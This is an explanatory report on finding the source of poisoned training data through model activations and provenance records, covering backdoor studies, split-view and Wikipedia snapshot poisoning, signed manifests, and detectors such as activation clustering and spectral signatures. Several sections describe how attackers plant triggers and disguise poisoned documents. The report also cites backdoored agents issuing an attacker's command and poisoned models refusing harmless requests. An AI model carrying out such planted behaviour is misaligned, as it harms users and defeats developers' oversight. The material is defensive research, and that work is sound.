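# Tracing poisoned training data to its source through model activations

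## Data poisoning, activations and the problem of finding the source

In a data poisoning attack, someone inserts or alters a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model does what the attacker wants. Large language models are vulnerable because developers train them largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. A developer who discovers an attack will want to know where the bad examples came from. One way to find out is to combine the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally when it processes an example) with stored records of each example's origin. No standard system does this. The approach joins techniques that separate groups of researchers built for different purposes.

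Suppose a company has trained a chatbot on ten million documents from 400 sources, including news sites, forums, code repositories and a few paid contractors. A few months after release, a customer reports that the chatbot produced random words in several languages when asked to summarise a web page. Engineers find the string "SUDO", in angle brackets, in the text of the page. The chatbot produces gibberish each time they paste the string into other requests, and works normally without it. The engineers now know what triggers the gibberish, but not which documents caused this behaviour or who supplied them.

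The right first step here is for the engineers to search the training data for the string, but that will not always be enough. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour triggered by file paths containing the word "anthropic". Searching a web-scale corpus for that word would return a great many innocent documents. They also cite work in which the trigger need not appear in the training data at all.

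### Poisoned, contaminated and clean-label records

A *record* is one training example, such as an image with its label, a document, or a prompt with one or more responses. Its *source* is where it came from, which may be a website, a contributor, an annotator, a device or another model. A *poisoned record* is one that somebody inserted or altered to change how the trained model behaves. A *contaminated record* causes bad behaviour by accident. Such records could come from a scraper that mangles one site's pages or an archive of old support transcripts full of rude answers.

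The literature does not use these words consistently. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues distinguish imperfect data curation from "intentional data contamination", which is poisoning in the sense just given. A developer needs to block a hostile source but may only need to repair a faulty one. At the start of an investigation, though, the developer may not know which it is facing.

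A *backdoor* is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the *trigger*. In the chatbot example, the gibberish is the behaviour and the SUDO string is the trigger. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the test questions do not contain the trigger. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model of the same size.

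Poisoning includes attacks other than backdoors. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) describes attacks on image classifiers that use no trigger. The attacker slightly alters some pictures of cats, and a classifier trained on them then mistakes one particular dog for a cat. The altered pictures still show cats, so their label, "cat", is still correct. Slightly changing a record's content while leaving its label correct is called *clean-label poisoning*. A dirty-label or label-flipping attack attaches a wrong label instead. Clean-label attacks can also use triggers. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), a study of systems that interpret speech, describes attackers who insert a trigger into the sound signal and keep the original label, and notes that these attacks are harder for a person curating the data to spot. According to *SAGE* (2026), such records pass inspections that would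 expose a flipped label immediately.

An attacker can poison training data without access to the labelling process. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) manipulated image classifiers with altered pictures of frogs. They used about 50 pictures when the classifier was trained from start to finish, and pointed out that an attacker could leave such pictures on the web for a scraper to collect. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) warns that a correctly labelled sample can still be poisoned. It also mentions an unusual attack that only re-orders the training data, which leaves no poisoned record to trace.

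Plain text has no labels, so the nearest counterpart is a poisoned document that reads as ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues wrote one of their poisoned documents as a commit message, the short note a programmer attaches to a code change. The harmful command appears in it as a routine installation step.

### Activations and layers

A neural network processes an input in stages called *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers that the layers compute for an input are the network's *activations* on that input. Unlike the weights, the activations change from one input to the next.

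Take a toy network that judges whether a product review is favourable. It receives three numbers: x₁, the count of praising words; x₂, the count of complaining words; and x₃, which is 1 if a certain odd string is present and 0 otherwise. The first layer computes three activations:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, 4x₃ − 1)

The second layer computes the verdict, h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃, and a positive number means a favourable review. Poisoned training data could have produced the 2h₃ term.

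| Review | Input | First-layer activations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one word of praise, three of complaint | (1, 3, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | −2 |
| B: the same review with the string added | (1, 3, 1) | (0, 2, 3) | 4 |
| C: a single complaint, with the string | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 3) | 5 |

B's input is closer to A's (a distance of 1) than to C's (about 2.2), but its activations are closer to C's (a distance of 1) than to A's (a distance of 3). The activations therefore group B and C, the two reviews that share the trigger, even though their texts have less in common than those of A and B. The example was constructed to give this result, and whether real networks behave this way is an empirical question.

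Real networks are also far larger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, has 28 layers and a hidden size of 3,584. The hidden size is the number of activations each layer passes on for every token, which is a word or part of one. That makes about 100,000 activations per token, counting only those passed between layers, and a document may have thousands of tokens. Anyone comparing millions of records therefore has to pick a layer and store a summary of its activations.

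Attackers can also use activations. In feature collision, one of the clean-label attacks that *SAGE* considers, the attacker adjusts a training picture until it produces nearly the same activations in an inner layer as the target picture. The adjusted picture still looks ordinary to a person and has the correct label.

### The 250-document study

Earlier work on poisoning during pretraining, the first phase in which a language model learns from bulk text, assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that means 260 million poisoned tokens, which would be hard to insert unnoticed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong for the attacks they tried. The team came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude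 models, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls this the largest study of data poisoning to date.

The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable weights of a network. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. It repeated the experiment for the two smaller sizes with half and with double the clean text. The team ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

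Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger (the SUDO string from the chatbot example) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour partly because researchers can measure it right after pretraining, while reliably measuring a backdoor that inserts vulnerable code requires further training.

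The team tested the attack by having each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase above 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, with an increase of more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

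The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

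The study did not establish that such backdoors survive the realistic post-training that turns a raw language model into a product. It also did not test more complex behaviours, such as an agent taking harmful actions, or methods for filtering the data and detecting the backdoor. An appendix gives some reason to doubt that the backdoors survive. When the team trained models with the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30% in GPT-3.5-Turbo after 100 examples, and almost to zero in an open model of 6.9 billion parameters.

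Later studies found opposite trends in how well poisoning survives clean training as models get larger. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. When a request contained the file-path trigger, their 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and smaller agents did so less often. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over its rival. After clean instruction training, about 40% of the effect remained in a 65-million-parameter model and under 15% in a 709-million-parameter model. The two teams planted different behaviours in models of different sizes, so neither result establishes what happens in a frontier model.

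The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor depends on the behaviour and the training method, so 250 is not a universal threshold. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, *SilentCall* (2026) found that no backdoor took hold below 750 poisoned examples, even where those made up 49% of the data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, which fine-tuned small add-on modules, 23 examples were enough for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *SilentCall* does confirm that adding clean data does not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples, which bears on how hard they are to find in a very large corpus.

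### From a poisoned model to a source

Detecting that a model is poisoned, finding the poisoned records and finding the source that supplied them are three separate tasks, and a developer can succeed at one but fail at the next. *SilentCall* reports that developers can easily detect a model trained on more poisoned than benign examples, even without knowing the trigger, because it also misbehaves on ordinary prompts. But detecting the poisoning doesn't narrow down which records in the training set caused it.

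Finding the poisoned records means working back from the model's behaviour to particular training examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) sets up a small version of this task with 5,000 instruction examples, 5% of them poisoned with the trigger "TY". The investigator starts from one prompt that elicits the bad response and, if successful, ends with a list of poisoned examples. To trace these to a source, the developer also needs provenance records, which show where each example came from and what happened to it afterwards.

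Researchers have already linked real suspect pages to their sources, but they knew the sources in advance. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. Some trap the crawler in endless generated pages, and one, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers started with three addresses that users had disclosed on Reddit and found 564 distinct documents from those addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. They also found one page from a crawler trap in FineWeb, a released training dataset. A developer with a misbehaving model has a harder task, because they have to work from the records back to an unknown source.

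Finding the source matters because deleting the poisoned records repairs only the current dataset. The site that supplied them will still be there at the next crawl, and it may have supplied others that the investigation missed. Filtering by content is a weak substitute for finding the source. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 66.5% of the code samples from Poison Fountain, yet 93.6% of its code passed a public curation pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real source code. A developer who knows the site's address can block it. If the cause was an accident, such as a faulty conversion step, the developer can repair that step and keep the source.

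### Four claims

Tracing bad behaviour to a source through activations rests on four claims:

1. Poisoned records leave a trace in the model's activations (trace).
2. An investigator can match that trace to the bad behaviour (match).
3. The matched records come disproportionately from one source or a few (concentration).
4. Removing that source from the training data removes the behaviour (causation).

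Each of these can fail while the others hold. A harmful record may leave a trace too faint to distinguish it from its neighbours. Hu and colleagues argue that their prose documents give anomaly filters little signal to detect. They did not test this with activations, but their documents are a reason not to assume that a trace will be visible. An investigator who starts from the behaviour might still find a record that looks unremarkable in a general scan.

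Matching can fail even when the trace is clear. For example, badly scanned pages may have unusual activations but nothing to do with the trigger. The method also matters. In the experiment in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, clean and poisoned examples were so similar that methods based on gradients (how each example would change the model's weights) did poorly, but a method that used the model's internal representations identified the poisoned ones with nearly 100% precision.

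How heavily poisoned documents cluster on particular websites depends on how the attacker planted them. Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who posts automated comments across many unrelated websites. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl and, after allowing for text extraction and filtering, estimated that 0.13% of attempted injections would reach a training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to plant 250 poisoned documents. A developer could find all 250 and match them to the behaviour, yet find no website that supplied a disproportionate number of them.

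Showing that a source caused the behaviour requires a separate test. A security blog that quotes the SUDO string to warn people about it could match the behaviour and supply many of the flagged records, but removing it would change nothing if the attack came from elsewhere. Removing a source that did contribute to the attack can also leave the behaviour unchanged. If two forums each supplied 250 poisoned documents to the chatbot, removing one would leave enough for the backdoor to survive. Hu and colleagues could test causation directly because they had planted the poison themselves and could pretrain comparison models without it. Those models never issued the attacker's command, with or without the trigger. A developer who only suspects a source has to remove it, retrain the model, and check whether the behaviour returns.

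## What a provenance record must contain

A provenance record describes where a training record came from and what happened to it before training. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), give as examples the device that gathered the data, its firmware version, a user ID and a timestamp. For text, a useful entry needs at least five fields. The company in the chatbot example might fill them in like this for one forum post:

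| Field | Example entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Forum 31, thread 2207, account "mossy_k" | Grouping records by website or contributor |
| Time | Fetched 14 March 2025, 09:12 UTC | Separating one month's crawl from the next |
| Collector | Company crawler, version 3.2 | Spotting a fault that affects many sources at once |
| Transformations | Menus and adverts stripped by script 12 | Finding the step at which the text changed |
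| Hash | 7c1e…90ab | Checking that the text is the text the crawler saved |

A *hash* is a short code computed from the content. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, changing a single comma produces a different code. Engineers who have only the text can also use its hash to look up the entry. Comparing two hashes shows whether the text changed, but not how or why, so the entry must also list the transformations.

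Official guidance asks for some of these fields. According to *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks developers to document how they obtained public training data, for instance by keeping the address of each scraped page with the date and time. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies. It goes further, recommending hashes and a signed database whose entries cannot be altered, with a new entry for each lasting change to a piece of data.

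### From the crawl to the training run

Under that rule, the forum post collects several linked entries on its way into the model:

| Stage | What happens | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The crawler saves the page | Source, time, crawler version, hash 7c1e |
| Extraction | A script strips menus and adverts | Script version, new hash b408, pointer back to 7c1e |
| Filtering | A quality classifier scores the text 0.81, above the cut-off of 0.60 | Classifier version, score, decision |
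| Deduplication | The same text turns up on forum 112 and a news aggregator, and the company keeps one copy | Sources, times and hashes of the other two copies |
| Mixing | The company uses forum text twice in the training run | The two training batches that contain the post |

The company should also keep entries for the documents it rejects. If a forum supplied three accepted pages and a thousand rejected ones full of random words, the rejected pages are evidence about the forum. The record should include how many times each document was repeated at the mixing stage. Developers often repeat sources they consider valuable, so a list of documents without these counts would understate how much of one source the model saw.

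These entries contain no activations, so a developer who wants to use both has to store them under a shared identifier. CalTrain, a system for training on several parties' private data, does this by storing a source and a hash with each activation fingerprint.

### Other things called provenance

Researchers also use "provenance" for a log of how each training example changed the model's weights. PoisonSpot, a backdoor defence, uses such a log. A log like this could show that document 4,471 pushed the model towards producing gibberish, but an investigator would still need a separate entry to learn which website the document came from.

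*Inference provenance* is the path of computation for a single input. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Hailemariam and colleagues, 2026) records this path as a graph. Each node is an activation, or a group of activations, that exceeds a threshold, and each connection shows that one activation contributed to another. The paper uses these graphs to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model. On a small image classifier, detectors trained and tested on the same type of attack had accuracy above 96%. In the toy review network, the graph for review B would contain h₂, h₃ and their connections to the verdict, but nothing about the training reviews that produced the 2h₃ term.

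A third use of the word concerns whether a model trained on a given dataset. A newspaper might want to prove that a company trained a model on its articles, and can mark them in advance to make this easier. A positive result would not connect any article to a particular misbehaviour.

### Finding bad sources without activations

Provenance records can expose a bad source on their own. Baracaldo and colleagues showed this with a method that compares models trained with and without each source. They assume that an attacker can corrupt some sources but not all of them, and cannot forge the provenance records. The method also needs a small set of trusted data, which somebody has checked by hand or collected under controlled conditions. It then works as follows:

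1. Choose a provenance field, such as the device that supplied each record, and group the untrusted records by it.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted records and another on everything except the first group.
3. Measure both models' accuracy on the trusted data.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, discard the group permanently.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining group.

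Testing groups of records can reveal poisoning that testing single records would miss, because a hundred poisoned records from the same device have a visible effect together, while the effect of one may be too small to measure. It also requires the developer to train far fewer models.

The experiments simulated devices that sent readings to a central support vector machine, a simple model that separates two classes with a boundary. The attacker flipped the labels of legitimate readings and moved the readings closer to the other class. With ten honest devices, two compromised ones and no defence, accuracy fell by about 20%. The method needed at least 120 trusted readings to do better than no defence, and with 280 it came close to a model trained only on legitimate data.

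With 50 readings per device, average accuracy varied with the share of compromised devices. The comparison method, Calibrated RONI, tests records individually.

| Compromised devices | Legitimate data only | No defence | Grouping by device | Calibrated RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
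| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing between the two classes. Grouping helped most when the attack was severe. When only 10% of devices were compromised, it did worse than no defence, which the team attributes to the heavy damage from wrongly discarding a whole group. The experiments also favoured grouping, because compromised devices sent only poisoned readings and honest devices sent none. A real forum would usually contain a few poisoned posts among thousands of ordinary ones.

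Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues addressed the false alarms in their 2018 follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*. They first ran trials to measure how much removing a group of legitimate data changes accuracy. They then discarded a suspect group only if removing it improved accuracy by more than the average change in those trials plus one standard deviation. With this adjustment and 300 trusted readings, the method still raised accuracy when 70% of the devices were compromised.

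#### When there is no trusted data

Without trusted data, the developer has to evaluate the models on records that may be poisoned. In that case, the method splits every group in half, one half for training and one for evaluation. When it tests a group, it leaves that group out of both the training and the evaluation data.

A small simulation in the 2017 paper shows why. The legitimate points lay on a line, with the true boundary between the classes at 0. Mislabeled poisoned points shifted the learned boundary to 2.84. Removing them from training brought it back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the poisoned points in the evaluation data now counted as errors. When the team also removed the source's points from the evaluation data, accuracy rose from 82% to 93% and the method flagged the source. This correction requires provenance records, because nothing else links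 a source's training points to its evaluation points.

One poisoned source can still hide another. In another simulation, source A shifted the boundary while source B placed wrongly labelled points between the shifted boundary and the true one. Removing A made B's points count as errors, so accuracy dropped from 89% to 78% and A appeared legitimate. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest re-checking every source whenever the method detects a poisoned one, because B can still be detected, and removing B makes A detectable too. For k sources, this raises the number of training runs from roughly k to roughly k². In a test on handwritten digits, the version without trusted data improved accuracy when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but not at 25% or more.

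#### Applying the method to a backdoor

The 2017 attacker wants to reduce overall accuracy, but a backdoor normally leaves it unchanged. If the chatbot company compared ordinary benchmark scores with and without each source, it would probably not find the poisoned one. It would have to measure how often the chatbot produces gibberish after the SUDO string, which it could do only because a customer happened to reveal the trigger. It would also have to retrain the chatbot about 400 times, once per source.

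Removing one source at a time would also miss the case where two forums each supplied enough poison to plant the backdoor. Baracaldo and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a variant that might do better. It starts with a model trained on trusted data and adds one source at a time. Adding either forum's data would produce the backdoor, provided the company had enough trusted text to train a working model.

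### What a signature proves

Grouping records by source is useful only if the source field is correct. An attacker who can edit the provenance records could attribute poisoned documents to an innocent website. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system called VAMP that guards against tampering. The publisher lists a dataset's metadata and hashes in a file called a manifest and signs it with a private key. A developer uses the matching public key to check who signed the manifest, then recomputes the hashes to check that the data has not changed since.

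Manifests can also point to other manifests. The manifest for a fine-tuned model can point to the original model and to the fine-tuning data, and the original model's manifest can point to its own datasets. These pointers form a *provenance graph*, which leads from a finished model back to everything its makers declared using. A developer who finds a poisoned dataset can follow the graph the other way to find the models trained on it.

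A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved this exact content. Checking the signature would reveal later changes to the dataset, whether made by an employee or by an attacker during download. It does not show that the content was harmless when the publisher signed it. Stokes and colleagues claim only to mitigate "one class" of data poisoning, and they ran no poisoning experiments.

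Authenticated data can still be poisoned, as an example in the 2018 follow-up paper shows. A regulator places sensors around factories to train a model to learn which emissions harm air quality. A factory manager releases a harmful chemical beside a sensor on days when the air is otherwise clean, so that the model does not associate the chemical with pollution. The sensor is genuine, nobody has tampered with it, and it signs every reading correctly. The NSA guidance similarly warns that content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to media files, help people judge whether a file is authentic but not whether its content is true.

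The signature still helps once the regulator suspects something, because the factory cannot plausibly claim that the readings came from somewhere else, and it could not have forged another factory's readings. How much this narrows the search depends on what the publisher signed. VAMP can hash a dataset whole or in chunks. If the chatbot company has only one signed manifest for ten million documents, it can show that nobody altered the collection, but it cannot tell which of the 400 sources supplied a given document.

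### Checking that the declared data was used

Even complete and accurate provenance records describe only the data a developer says it used. An employee could record a clean batch of examples and train on a poisoned one. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for this called Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which a trainer and an auditor start from the same copy of the model.

The trainer performs one training step on a batch of data, then gives the auditor the new weights, the batch, the random seed and the other settings. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layer or last few layers, then measures the distance between the two sets of weights. If the trainer used the declared batch, the two sets should be almost identical. The auditor sets the threshold for this distance by measuring how much honest runs differ from each other.

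When checking a single training step, the auditor can save time by repeating only the last layers. This doesn't distort the comparison, because both parties compute the update from the same starting weights. Over several steps, the trainer's earlier layers change while the auditor's stay frozen, which makes the comparison less reliable, so the protocol checks one step at a time. In the fastest case, checking took about a third as long as training.

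Seddik and colleagues tested the check while fine-tuning four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker wanted the models either to refuse harmless requests or to comply with harmful ones. In most of the models, checking only the last layer was enough to detect an undeclared change when 10% of the batch was poisoned. For Llama 3.2 1B, 50% of the batch had to be poisoned, though including a few more layers improved detection. When the trainer secretly ran three extra poisoned steps, the distance was more than three times that of a single poisoned step.

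The trainer and auditor need identical hardware. The team did not test pretraining or batches with less than 10% poison, though the 250-document attack needed a far smaller share. The protocol checks only whether the declared batch produced the reported weights. If the poisoned documents were in the declared batch, the auditor would reproduce the trainer's result exactly and approve it.

### How origin is lost or falsified

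#### Pages that change after indexing

A source field can be accurate and still mislead an investigator. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images later. By then, a domain may have expired and someone else may have bought it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. They call this attack split-view poisoning because the dataset's maintainer and its later users see different content at the same address. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy.

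A hash recorded when an item is indexed lets users reject the item if it has since changed. The maintainers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. However, websites also change images for harmless reasons, such as resizing them. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million available images. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

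Wikipedia has a different weakness. It publishes snapshots twice a month, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a snapshot would copy a given article. An attacker could make a harmful edit just beforehand, and the snapshot would keep it even if a volunteer reversed it soon afterwards. Ignoring bans and limits on editing, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get harmful edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. An entry that names only "Wikipedia" and the snapshot date would be correct but of little help, because the investigator needs the article's revision number and the account that made the edit.

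#### Merged duplicates and synthetic text

A provenance record must list every website where a document appeared, even after duplicate copies are deleted. Suppose an attacker posts a poisoned page on a forum and a news aggregator copies it. If the deduplication program finds the aggregator's copy first and discards both the forum's copy and its entry in the record, engineers will later block the aggregator and keep crawling the forum. The NSA guidance recommends removing duplicates, but it also suggests trusting an image and caption only if they appear together on many websites. A developer can do both only if the record keeps the full list of websites. The record also needs a separate hash for each near-duplicate, because the trigger may appear in only one version.

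The origin of synthetic text can be even harder to trace. If the company asks a language model to rewrite forum posts as questions and answers, the new text has a different hash and may share few phrases with the original. Its entry should name the generating model and its version, the prompt, and the original posts. If the entry omits the posts, text based on a poisoned post from forum 31 would enter the training data with a language model as its only recorded source.

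Even a complete entry may not trace the bad behaviour to its source, because the generating model could have learned it from its own training data, which another company may hold. The NSA guidance recommends that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build, give assurances about their data sources and certify that the data contained no known compromised material. These assurances do not give the user any records to search.

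#### Missing documentation

Often the dataset never had adequate records. Carlini and colleagues originally studied ten datasets, and only two, both small collections of faces, included cryptographic hashes of the images. Most of the popular download scripts for those two did not check the hashes. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version also lacked them. The NSA guidance advises developers to check that metadata is complete and consistent before training.

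Carlini and colleagues' search for real attacks shows how much harder an investigation becomes without records. They looked for domains that had changed both owner and images since the dataset's release. For CC3M they had the original images, and comparing them with the current ones by visual similarity turned up one suspect, a reseller whose site returned an advertisement for every request. For LAION-400M nobody had saved the original files, so they compared numerical summaries of the images. About 183 million images had changed by August 2022. The team examined a few thousand of the 4.2 million affected domains and found none that looked malicious.

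## When poisoned records stand apart in activations

A developer can look for poisoned records, without knowing where they came from, by comparing the activations that the training records produce in the trained model. This works only if poisoned records leave a trace that distinguishes them from clean ones, which is the first of the four claims.

Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a sticky note on them to a road-sign dataset and labels them "speed limit". The trained classifier gives these pictures the same answer as real speed-limit signs, but it responds to the features of a stop sign together with the note instead of the features of a speed-limit sign. The activations that lead to the answer should therefore differ, much as reviews A and B in the toy network differed in h₃.

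Text classifiers also rely on the trigger in this way. In *Unmasking Backdoors*, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) examined poisoned versions of BERT and two related language models. When a sentence contained a trigger such as the rare word "cf", that word dominated the model's attention weights, which control how much each token influences the processing of the others. It also dominated the gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to each word. Das and colleagues use these signals to detect triggered inputs once a model is in use, not to filter training data.

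### Activation clustering

The best-known early test for such a trace is activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, developed mainly at IBM. Three of them had also worked on Baracaldo and colleagues' method of removing one source at a time. Activation clustering needs neither the trigger nor any trusted data:

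1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training record through the network and save the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output.
3. Group the saved activations by class.
4. Compress each record's activations to about ten numbers, because distances between points become less informative when there are thousands of dimensions.
5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns each record to the nearer one.
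6. Decide whether either cluster contains poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide whether a cluster is poisoned. The most reliable is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster, then use the new network to classify the records in that cluster. If the cluster held 100 "speed limit" pictures and the new network classified 90 as stop signs and 5 as speed limits, the ratio of speed limits to stop signs would be 5/90, or about 0.06. A ratio below 1 means that the cluster is probably poisoned. The test also shows which class the attacker took the pictures from.

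A second option, which takes less compute, is to compare cluster sizes, since poison should form a small cluster while clean data should split more evenly. The third option is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data.

The team tested the method on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), road signs (LISA) and film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. To poison the reviews, the team added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to positive reviews as a trigger, then labelled them negative. The table gives F1 scores, which combine *precision* (the share of flagged records that are poisoned) and *recall* (the share of poisoned records that the method flags).

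| Data | Poisoned share of the target class | F1 with activations | F1 with raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10% | 99.96% | 15.8% |
| LISA road signs | 15% and 33% | 100% | Not tested |
| Film reviews | 10% | 100% | Not tested |

The low score for raw pixels shows that the network's processing made the poison much easier to separate. The method also worked when the legitimate examples in a class varied. When the team merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, the F1 score was still 99.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network had to learn to tell a 4 from the merged class but not a 7 from an 8, so the activations for 7s and 8s stayed close together.

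Poisoned clusters were harder to identify by size or silhouette score than by retraining, though those two tests took less computation. In the retraining test, poisoned clusters had ratios of 0.13 or less, and clean ones had ratios of 3.5 or more. But some clean classes split 70/30, so a developer who relied on size would need to know roughly how much poison to expect. For one class of road signs, the silhouette score was 0.09 both with and without poison.

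In all these experiments, poison made up about a tenth or more of the target class. The share in the 250-document study was far smaller. Splitting millions of documents into two clusters would probably separate two kinds of ordinary text, such as code and prose, and leave the 250 poisoned documents inside one cluster.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each record an *anomaly score*, a number for how far its activations lie from those of comparable records. The comparable records here are the others in its class. The method subtracts the class's average activations from each record's activations, then finds the direction v in which the results vary most. A record's score is its squared projection on that direction:

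score of record i = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

Here rᵢ is the record's activation vector, r̄ is the class average and v has length 1. For example, a class of ten records with two activations each might have an average of (0, 1).

| Records | Activations | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clean | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Four clean | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Two poisoned | (0, 5) | (0, 4) | 16 |

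The variance is 0.8 horizontally and 4 vertically, so v is vertical. The clean records differ from each other only horizontally, which does not affect their scores.

The direction of greatest variance reveals the poisoned records because two groups with different averages add variance along the line between those averages. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the two averages are a distance d apart, the extra variance is ε(1 − ε)d². In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4, which is all of the vertical variance.

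Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the two groups if

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. This means that rarer poison has to lie further from the clean records. With 10% of the class poisoned, the required distance is about 8σ, and with 0.1% it is about 77σ. The method can also work when the condition does not hold. In the example d² is 25 and the formula asks for 30, yet the scores separate the records perfectly.

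The developer has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned records. The method then deletes one and a half times that many from each class, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the network. With a limit of two, it would delete three of the ten records in the example, one of them clean. It would also delete three records from every clean class. A high score therefore makes a record suspicious, but a developer would still have to check whether the high-scoring records share a source.

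The team tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class and put a small mark on each as the trigger. In most runs the method deleted all or nearly all of the poisoned images. It did worst on planes labelled as birds, where it missed 57 of 250 poisoned images. Even so, the share of marked planes that the network classified as birds fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

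In the main experiments, the backdoor worked less than 90% of the time in all four runs that left ten or more poisoned images. This suggests the trace is fainter when the network has only partly learned the trigger. The team found no usable signal in the raw images.

### Detecting weaker traces

Spectral signatures fail if the poison is too close to the clean records. If the two poisoned records in the example were at (0, 2) instead of (0, 5), the vertical variance would be 0.64. This is less than the horizontal variance of 0.8, so v would be horizontal. The clean records would still score 1, but the poisoned ones would score 0.

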